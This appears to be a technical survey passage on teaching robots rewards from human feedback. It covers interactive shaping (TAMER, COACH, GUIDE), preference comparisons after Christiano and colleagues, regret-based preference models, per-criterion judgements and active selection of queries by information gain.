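To predict the signal for an action, Nexi averaged the signals from the most similar situations in which it had taken that action before. It shrank each of these towards zero according to how different the situation was, so that a few harsh signals early on wouldn't put it off the action altogether. It learned five behaviours:

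| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

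Knox was the only trainer, so these times show that the training is possible, but not how long other people would need. He taught "go to" first. By the time he taught the others, he had more practice and a better strategy, and the researchers had fixed two faults.

Almost all the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer saw and what the robot registered. Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so feedback could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and each other action 1.5 seconds, which left enough visible movement to judge. The most common problem was that the object sometimes left the cameras' range, and Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer judged the robot by the object's real position. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this. Simulations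 generally have neither problem, which is a reason to be careful with the many results that come only from games.

### Deep TAMER and learning from images

Nexi's learner had only two inputs, but Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, trained a neural network on the screen of the Atari game Bowling, where each state consisted of two images with 51,200 numbers in total. Before anyone trained the agent, they used random play to train a network to compress these to 100 numbers. Human signals were then needed only to train a small network that took the 100 numbers as input. The agent also stored each signal and learned from it repeatedly, making an update from this store every 10 steps, although a new signal arrived only about every 25.

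Warnell and colleagues also changed how the agent measures its error. TAMER compares the signal with the weighted average of its predictions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately and then weights the errors. Suppose the three predictions in the earlier example had been 2, 0.5 and 1. Their weighted average is 1, so a signal of +1 would not change TAMER's predictions, whereas Deep TAMER would move the 2 and the 0.5 towards 1. The researchers suspect that this is closer to what people mean, since a signal applies to individual actions.

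Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15, giving around 1,000 signals each. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes. By the end, six of the nine agents played better than their trainer and the other three played about as well. The original TAMER, with its linear model, didn't learn a useful policy from the same images. Bowling suits this kind of training, though, because each throw involves only a few important decisions and the result appears within seconds.

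The trainers' timing is harder to reconcile with TAMER's assumption that trainers will foresee an action's effects and respond at once. They tended to wait until the pins fell, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A delay window stretching up to 4 seconds worked better than one concentrated around half a second. Waiting works in a short game, but if a robot's mistake takes several minutes to show, a window long enough to include it would also include hundreds of irrelevant actions.

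### COACH and praise for improvement

TAMER also assumes that trainers give an action the same signal however well the robot usually behaves. Knox and Stone had already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

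People rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one. Whether the same step earned praise or blame therefore depended on what the dog had done before. However, the researchers had labelled the dogs in advance, which invited comparison.

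MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human signals resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return that the robot can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the robot with the mug has three routes, with expected returns of 0 over the keyboard, 6 by a long detour and 10 by a short one. These invented numbers give the following advantages:

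| What the robot usually does | Over the keyboard | Long detour | Short detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes over the keyboard | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the long detour | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the short detour | −10 | −4 | 0 |

Owners praise a clumsy robot for taking the long detour but criticize a skilled robot for doing the same. They gradually stop praising a robot for taking the short detour once it does so habitually.

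Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't predict signals. It uses each signal f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(s, a) is the probability of the action that the robot took, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. If the signals match the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. The trainer can't see the policy, however, and has to estimate it by watching.

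MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. COACH applied each signal to the action from 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to those before it. For −1 and +1, the strength halved about every half-second further back, while a +4 reached back several minutes and could reward a whole sequence of actions. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. To teach one of these behaviours, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then sent a +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

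TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps. MacGlashan and colleagues also showed how TAMER can fail if its assumption about human feedback is wrong. They used a rapid burst of praise to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward. The single signal was weaker than the earlier burst, so the robot's prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour.

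COACH can fail if people grade actions on a fixed scale. Suppose they give 0.6 to a passable action and 1 to the best one. COACH makes the passable action more likely each time the robot takes it. Over a long enough run, the best action should become the most likely because it gains more each time, but in a two-minute session the robot could settle on whatever it tried first. General encouragement would make this worse by making everything the robot does more likely.

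The robot comparison is weak evidence about which error is more common, because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The dog experiment is good evidence against fixed grades, but the advantage doesn't fit its results very well either. If feedback followed the advantage, a dog that repeated its usual "alright" route would get a signal near zero, but it got −18.3. People seem to compare the behaviour with the goal they have in mind as well as with the learner's habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later tested a version of COACH that learns from camera-like input, the raw pixels of the game Minecraft.

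### What trainers try to communicate

TAMER and COACH both treat human feedback as a comment on behaviour, not as a reward for the robot to accumulate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared these two interpretations using a virtual animal-training task. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and on a learner that changed over time in another. Both experiments supported the first interpretation.

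People sometimes use signals to suggest what the robot should do next. In Sophie's kitchen, trainers could click on an object to attach a signal to it, and the instructions described these signals as feedback. Even so, 15 of the 18 people praised the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. This made sense only as a hint to use the object next, because leaving it there was never part of baking the cake. Sophie's algorithm treated the hint as a reward for what had already happened. Many people later stopped attaching signals to objects, and some said it didn't seem to work. TAMER and COACH would also treat such a hint as feedback on the past, since they apply signals only to earlier actions.

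The evidence on whether trainers give less feedback over time is mixed. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers did, and note that either tiredness or rising standards could explain the decline. Thomaz and colleagues expected the same decline, but in their study the rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants gave an average of 0.77 signals per action, and said in interviews that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Perhaps people keep giving feedback while they can see progress and stop when the agent seems as good as it will get, as the Tetris trainers did.

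The timing of feedback also affects its content. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. Some participants could give a thumbs up or down about the robot's distance whenever they liked, while the others had to answer a prompt after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more responses (9.2 on average, compared with 5.2), but 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% in the voluntary group. Voluntary feedback was also a much better predictor of how safe people later said they had felt.

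The prompt may have encouraged praise, because it appeared just after the robot completed a delivery. It also asked whether the robot had kept enough distance, and the robot always stopped before a collision. The robot followed a fixed navigation program, so the experiment can't show which kind of feedback would have trained it better. Still, the result suggests that asking for more signals can simply produce more praise.

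### Continuous scores and learned stand-ins

Until recently, most studies of live training had fewer than ten trainers, who were often the designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people who had no experience of the tasks or algorithms. These trainers scored the agent at every step by moving a mouse up and down a scale instead of pressing buttons. The researchers used the same fixed delay for everyone, 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games (finding treasure and catching an opponent). They chose these delays by testing themselves.

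Each person gave feedback for 10 minutes while a neural network learned to imitate their scores. The network then provided the feedback for another 10 minutes. In the maze games, GUIDE achieved a success rate up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 50%, though the comparison isn't entirely even because GUIDE also learned from the game's rewards, while Deep TAMER learned only from people. The 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole.

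GUIDE adds the human score to the game's reward and uses a γ of 0.99, the same arrangement that produced positive circuits in the earlier example. The design of the maze games may explain why the agents didn't wander around collecting praise. They lost 1 point at each step and the human score could be at most 1, so a loop could never earn more than zero in total, while reaching the target earned 10. A robot task without a penalty for each step wouldn't have this protection.

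A model trained to stand in for a human trainer also learns that person's shifting standards. *Pref-GUIDE* reuses the GUIDE recordings but compares scores only within five-second windows, during which a person's standards probably stay about the same. The ten scores in a window make 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. The researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model for each person. With feedback from the 15 people who had the highest test scores, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games, but with feedback from all 50 people it did slightly worse at finding treasure.

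The researchers then had all 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained new models on the share of votes. This gave the best results for both groups, and in the two maze games it outperformed a dense reward that experts had written by hand. However, it requires much more human time, since fifty 10-minute sessions come to more than eight hours of live feedback for each maze game. Neither GUIDE nor *Pref-GUIDE* used a physical robot, so they avoided the kind of lag and lost tracking that spoiled Nexi's early sessions.

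Another option is to teach people to give better rewards. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface where people set a reward on a slider and then see the ideal value beside their own. The tasks get harder as people improve. People learn, for example, that a good reward discourages large, jerky actions that could damage the robot. The practice tasks need a known ideal reward, so the approach depends on people applying the skill to tasks where nobody has written one.

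## Asking which of two behaviours is better

In a preference query, a person watches two recordings of a robot and picks the better one. They don't have to keep to a numerical scale, as in reward sketching, or react within a second or two, as in interactive shaping. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made this earlier idea work with deep neural networks and about an hour of human time, and much of the later work on robots follows their method. Each answer records only which recording the person preferred, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. The person might be adding up the good and bad moments in each recording, or judging how well the robot chose its actions. They might also be judging by several criteria at once.

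### From clicks to a reward for every step

In Christiano and colleagues' system, people answer queries while the robot is still training. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more predicted reward, and software shows a person pairs of short clips from the policy's recent trajectories.

People compare whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step separately, and the sum of these scores is the clip's return in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for one answer is the same logarithmic penalty as before, called the cross-entropy, in a form that also allows for ties:

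loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A) + μ(B) · log P(B)]

If the person picks A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If they call it a tie, both are 0.5.

If the person chooses A in the earlier example, where A has a 73% chance, training raises the score of every step in A and lowers the score of every step in B, in proportion to the remaining 27%. The answer doesn't show which step made A better, so the network has to learn this from many pairs. A movement that keeps appearing in the chosen clips gains reward, while the changes to a movement equally common in chosen and rejected clips roughly cancel. If the person calls a tie instead, the loss starts at 0.81, and training brings the two returns together until they are equal and the loss is 0.69.

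People have to keep comparing clips throughout training because the robot's behaviour changes. Clips of a robot falling over contain little information about how it should run. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from a randomly initialised policy at the start of training. After that, the researchers gradually asked for comparisons less often, halving the rate by two million time steps. When they tried collecting every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not learn to score, which led to very long rallies.

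### What simulated robots learned from 700 answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, including making a one-legged robot hop, making a four-legged one walk and balancing a pendulum. People answered 700 queries per task, taking 3 to 5 seconds on each. The researchers hid the simulator's true reward for each task from the robot but used it to grade the results and to generate automatic answers for comparison.

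With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as automatic ones and equally efficient. With 1,400 automatic answers, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. The results for human answers are less certain, because each task had only one training run with them and one of the researchers answered the queries for two of the eight tasks.

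The robots also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour, the one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. After 800 queries, another robot could move forward on one leg. The researchers answered these queries themselves and judged the results from videos. Comparisons work well for backflips because people can easily recognise one, but would struggle to demonstrate it with a robot's joints or write a formula for it.

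The contractors in the main experiment received criteria for choosing the better clip. For the hopping robot, their instructions put movement to the right first and used height only as a tiebreaker. For the four-legged robot, standing upright came first, which is apparently why human answers worked much better than automatic ones on that task. So some of what the reward model learned from people came from the researchers' decisions about which qualities mattered most.

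### Clips, ties and the number of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips in the robot tasks. They found that longer clips made each answer more useful, but less useful per frame. Comparing single frames would have required many more answers to reach the same performance. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to choose the shortest clips in that range.

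A clip of a second and a half may be long enough to judge a hop, but it is too short to show whether a robot has set a table properly. Torne and colleagues show people two complete attempts, because clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. One clip might show the robot reaching for a plate and the other putting down a cup. The drawback is that each answer then covers hundreds of steps. Using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole trajectories in simpler tasks, with less than ten times as much human time.

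Comparisons also avoid problems with the scale of scores. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the true total reward of each clip, even though these totals contained no human error. This is probably because rewards varied so much in size.

Designers also have to decide what to do when neither clip is better. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "tie" or "can't tell", then trained on the ties and discarded the "can't tell" answers. Torne and colleagues discarded ties as well, which is simpler but loses the information that a visible difference didn't matter to the person.

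Recent experiments still typically use a few hundred comparisons per task. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, which made 500 answers per task. Other published counts may understate how many human answers a method needs. *SPEAR* (2026) points out that many systems and benchmarks take their answers from a scripted teacher with access to the true reward, which never gets tired or misjudges a distance. If human answers are sometimes half as efficient, as Christiano and colleagues found, a method that needs 500 scripted answers could need 1,000 human ones. One benchmark, B-Pref, tests for this by giving its simulated teachers deliberate flaws, according to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026). The survey also describes how PEBBLE, a later training method, reduces the number of labels needed. The choice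 of pairs matters too, and Merker and colleagues select pairs that differ in the features the robot still has to learn about.

### Reward in the clip, or distance from the best choice

The method above assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

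regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return that the robot could still earn from a position if it made no mistakes from then on.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it delivers a mug to a seat six steps away, so V* is −6 at the start. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the seat, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| | Towards the seat | Away from the seat |
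|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from where the clip ends | −4 | −8 |
| Sum of these | −6 | −10 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If people compare total reward, they should choose each clip half the time. If they compare regret, the formula gives the clip with less regret a 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98%, chance of being chosen. The numbers match those in an example from Knox and colleagues, who expect most readers to prefer the robot that is getting closer. In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. Total reward favours the first car because it has lost no points yet.

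Regret also separates good decisions from good luck. Buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked. Neither assumption allows for people's tendency to give too much weight to rare disasters. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled this tendency for robots that move among people. In tests with simulated users who had this bias, their method recovered better rewards than the usual assumption did.

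Answers that reflect regret can also be more informative. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0 points, or a risky one with equal chances of winning some points and losing 10. A person who always picks the clip with more reward will rank a win first, the safe route second and a loss last, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11. But the risky route is better on average only if a win is worth more than 10. A person who judges by regret will prefer the risky route if a win is worth 11 points and the safe route if it is worth 9, so the robot can learn which to take.

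Knox and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited comparisons, answers that follow regret always identify a reward function with the correct best policies, whereas answers that follow total reward sometimes can't. One reason is that answers based on total reward may not determine the reward function's zero point. If the robot gained a point per step instead of losing one, the two mug clips would still have equal rewards, but the robot's best plan would be never to deliver the mug. Answers based on regret would change accordingly.

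### How people judged a delivery game

To test the two assumptions on real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two with each move. It could also pass over coins and roadblocks. People learned these values as amounts of money and played the game themselves before comparing three-step clips of it. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, the study had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

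The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 56% to the answer the person chose, and the total-reward model about 54%. This is a small improvement, and both models left much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

A more flexible model, which weighted each part of the regret formula separately, fitted even better, with a loss of 0.55. The reward in the clip had a weight of 1, the value of the final position 0.94 and the value of the starting position −0.53. Pure regret would give weights of 1, 1 and −1, and total reward would give 1, 0 and 0. People seem to care a great deal about where the robot ends up, but to make only about half the allowance for a bad start that regret would. Allowing for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to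 the fit.

With fewer than about 90 comparisons, rewards learned under the regret assumption led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned under the total-reward assumption, but with 180 or more, both always did. If anything, the experiment gave the total-reward assumption an advantage, because the researchers had added some pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, rewards learned under that assumption produced policies worse than random movement.

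The regret assumption would be harder to use on a real robot. Calculating regret requires the best possible return under each candidate reward, which in principle means solving the whole task again every time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a library of policies computed in advance, which is feasible on a small grid. People also have to recognise good behaviour, which may be easy for a delivery van but difficult for a robot arm with seven joints. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people need to understand only where the robot's current policy is likely to lead, not what the best policy would do.

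### Why total reward often works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for how so many robots have learned from methods that assume people judge total reward, even if people judge regret. When answers follow regret, these methods learn something close to the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for the rest. In the mug example, each step towards the seat scores 0 and each step away scores −2.

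This function differs from the true reward, which was −1 for every step, but it has the same best policy. It is also easier to learn from, because it shows immediately whether a step was a mistake. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from this function than from the true reward.

Comparisons of equally long clips can't ensure that the best action scores exactly 0, which causes problems when the learned function is used as a reward. If good steps score slightly above 0, the robot can earn an unlimited total by going in circles, much like the positive circuits in interactive shaping. If every possible loop loses points, the robot does best by ending the episode, even when it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with simply taking the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of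 those the difference was in the direction expected from this bias.

One remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode ends, with a reward fixed at 0. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias entirely. Another is to make every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this, though for a different reason: if an episode ends whenever the robot falls, the robot can learn that falling matters without any human feedback.

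### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Christiano and colleagues may already have done this through their instructions to contractors. They told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and, in the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Someone who follows these instructions closely will answer more as the total-reward model predicts.

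Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of influencing people's answers. They showed some people the total reward or the regret of each clip, taught others to calculate one of these, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on total reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret.

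| What the researchers did | Intended basis for answers | Did answers move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figures | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the figures | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the same game | Total reward | Yes | No |
| Trained people on the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
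| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changed the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Showing the figures had a clear effect in groups of about 40 people, while the other experiments had nine or ten people per group. However, showing the figures works only if someone already knows the reward. The results in the last column are also less certain than those in the third, because the researchers compared performance curves instead of using a statistical test.

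Training people to judge by total reward made their answers fit the total-reward model better, but the reward learned from those answers was worse. The researchers attribute this to information those answers lack. Training people to judge by regret didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because it was tiring. People trained on regret said they found it harder to concentrate than those trained on total reward. Yet in the new game, the answers of people with no special training fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on total reward fitted the total-reward model. So people may not need to learn to judge regret, even if calculating it is hard work for them.

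Changing the question is the easiest option, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, neither of two new wordings significantly moved answers in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", unintentionally moved answers towards regret.

### Comparing two attempts on several criteria

Even a person who follows the model perfectly may not know which recording is better overall. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of a spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Christiano and colleagues handled such conflicts by ranking the criteria in their instructions. In *Freeform Preference Learning*, people instead name criteria in their own words, such as "hygiene"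 or "speed", and choose the better attempt on each one.

The reward model gives an attempt a separate return for every criterion and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each one. The loss for a pair of attempts adds up the usual penalty over all the criteria that the person judged:

loss = −Σ log P(the chosen attempt wins on criterion k)

If behaviour A is faster and behaviour B is cleaner, a person can correctly prefer A for speed and B for cleanliness, because each answer applies to a different return. If both answers applied to a single overall return, one would favour A and the other would favour B.

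In the real-robot experiments, a single vision-language model produces all the scores. It receives the camera images and a question that names the criterion. People often use different words for the same thing, so answers about "fast" can help the model score "speed". At each moment, the model can also use earlier images from the attempt to judge things that a single frame doesn't show, such as whether the robot has already put down the large plate.

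The policy keeps the criteria separate too. The researchers score every stored attempt on each criterion and rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They then train the policy to predict the robot's next action from the current images and a line of text listing the scores, for example a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1:

π(action | observation, criterion 1: score, …, criterion K: score)

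The policy learns what the robot did in attempts that were fast, slow, clean or dirty. When the robot is in use, an operator enters high scores for the qualities they want, and the policy produces the kind of actions that went with such scores. The researchers can then collect new attempts, ask for more comparisons and repeat the process.

They compared this method with others on four tasks, using a real arm and 20 attempts per method on each task:

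| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, many more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |

The average was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method, which used no preferences. The last row tests whether the method did well only because it had more answers. For three of the four tasks, the researchers collected at least about as many overall preferences as they had separate judgements in total across all pairs, and the extra answers barely helped.

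 That came to 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task, for example.

The bowl task somewhat inflates the gap. The operator chooses one of three bowls by entering a high score for it, which a policy trained on one overall score doesn't allow. Without this task, the gap is still 33 points, with averages of 73% for separate criteria and 40% for the next best method.

People named their own criteria only in the toast task, where 295 pairs of attempts yielded over 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. These labels fell into six topics, including hygiene, speed and plating quality. For the other three tasks, the researchers set the criteria in advance. The results therefore support judging each criterion separately much more strongly than they support letting people choose the criteria.

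People watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions, so each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference, which the researchers round to about 50% less time. At that ratio, each pair would still take longer in total, with the five judgements per pair in the toast task taking about 2.7 times as long as a single overall preference.

Keeping the criteria separate also let a simulated robot combine qualities that never appeared together in its training data. The data contained fast and slow attempts at placing a nut on the left peg, but only slow attempts for the right peg. When the researchers requested both speed and the right peg, the robot took about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences. On another simulated task, putting objects into containers in the correct order, the advantage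 (84% compared with 79%) was too small to be sure of.

With this method, the annotator no longer has to decide how much speed to give up for care. The operator makes that decision when setting the target scores. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can be difficult to choose, and that each policy works with a fixed list of criteria.

### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A smaller change is to keep the single overall choice and ask people to explain it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of paths, a person chose the better path and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter route.

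The reward model has to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal representation, and its loss is

loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × smoothness penalty

The reason loss is meant to make the network represent what people say they care about. The smoothness penalty discourages rewards that are very large or that change abruptly from one step to the next. Once the reward model is trained, the vehicle learns from the sum of an ordinary task reward and the model's output, which is weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

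People's reasons for a choice contain less information than separate comparisons. A reason covers only the advantages of the chosen path, so if someone picks a path for its safe clearance, the model doesn't learn that the rejected path was shorter. But reasons are quick to collect and can help a reward model ignore coincidences in its training data.

Nayak and colleagues tested each part of the loss separately. They measured how often the vehicle reached the goal and how often three people preferred its paths without knowing which policy produced them. Each cell gives the results for weights of 0.1 and 0.2, in that order.

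| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Choices, with the smoothness penalty | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the smoothness penalty | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Adding reasons to choices helped, especially in the blind comparisons, but the smoothness penalty helped at least as much and required no extra work. With the penalty in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other and made almost no difference to people's preferences. The combined version did keep the vehicle furthest from obstacles at both weights. With only three judges and four test scenes, the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped the model learn what people valued or mainly kept it from learning an erratic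 reward.

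## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The answer to a preference query contains at most one bit of information, and many pairs of clips yield far less. For example, if the robot stays well away from the laptop in both clips, the answer can't show how much the robot's owner cares about the laptop. Active selection chooses each pair by estimating how much the answer would narrow down the reward. This can save a lot of human time, although random pairs worked about as well in some recent experiments.

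### How much an answer is worth

Active selection requires a record of what the robot doesn't yet know. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible reward weights w, and updates it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w)

The Bradley-Terry model usually gives P(answer | w), the chance that a person with weights w would choose that answer. The best question is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about w the most.

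The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H. For a choice between two clips, where p is the chance that the person picks the first,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights is the mutual information between the weights and the answer, or information gain:

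I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Here E is an average over the answers the person might give. The same quantity can take another form, in which E is an average over the weights in the belief:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Asking Easy Questions* why the second form is helpful. Its first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. Its second term is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the robot knew their weights exactly. A question therefore scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

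Suppose the robot with the mug has two equally likely hypotheses, that its owner cares mostly about the laptop or mostly about keeping the mug low. Trajectory A swings wide of the laptop but lifts the mug high, while B passes close and stays low. The owner has a 90% chance of picking A under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second. The overall chance is 50%, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The owner's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits under either hypothesis, and the information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the owner picks A, the robot's confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%.

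The table compares this question with two others. The last column is for an older score, volume removal.

| Chance of picking A under each hypothesis | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.50 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.18 |

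In the second row, the answer is completely uncertain, but only because the owner has no preference under either hypothesis. In the third row, the question is easy, but we can't use the answer to tell the hypotheses apart.

With realistic features there are infinitely many possible weights, so the software averages over a sample drawn from the belief. Bıyık and colleagues scored a pool of 500,000 candidate pairs this way. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so they chose one question at a time. They proved that, with a finite pool and no sampling error, asking about three times as many questions this way gathers at least 95% as much information as the best sequence.

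### From volume removal to easier questions

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced volume removal for choosing questions about a simulated self-driving car. Each answer makes some reward weights less plausible, and the method looks for the question expected to remove the most probability from the belief about the weights. For two clips, the expected share removed is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the overall chances of each answer. The method also generated new trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics. It learned the reward faster than versions that didn't select questions or didn't generate trajectories.

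Volume removal can score a worthless question as highly as the most useful one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score, although comparing them reveals nothing about the person's preferences. The method still works in practice because the search for the best pair usually stops at a local optimum and so misses such pairs.

Even when the trajectories differ, the question can be very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres a second. Splitting the range in half leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second, which look the same. Information gain avoids such questions without a separate rule about difficulty, because a question scores lower when the person would be unsure of the answer.

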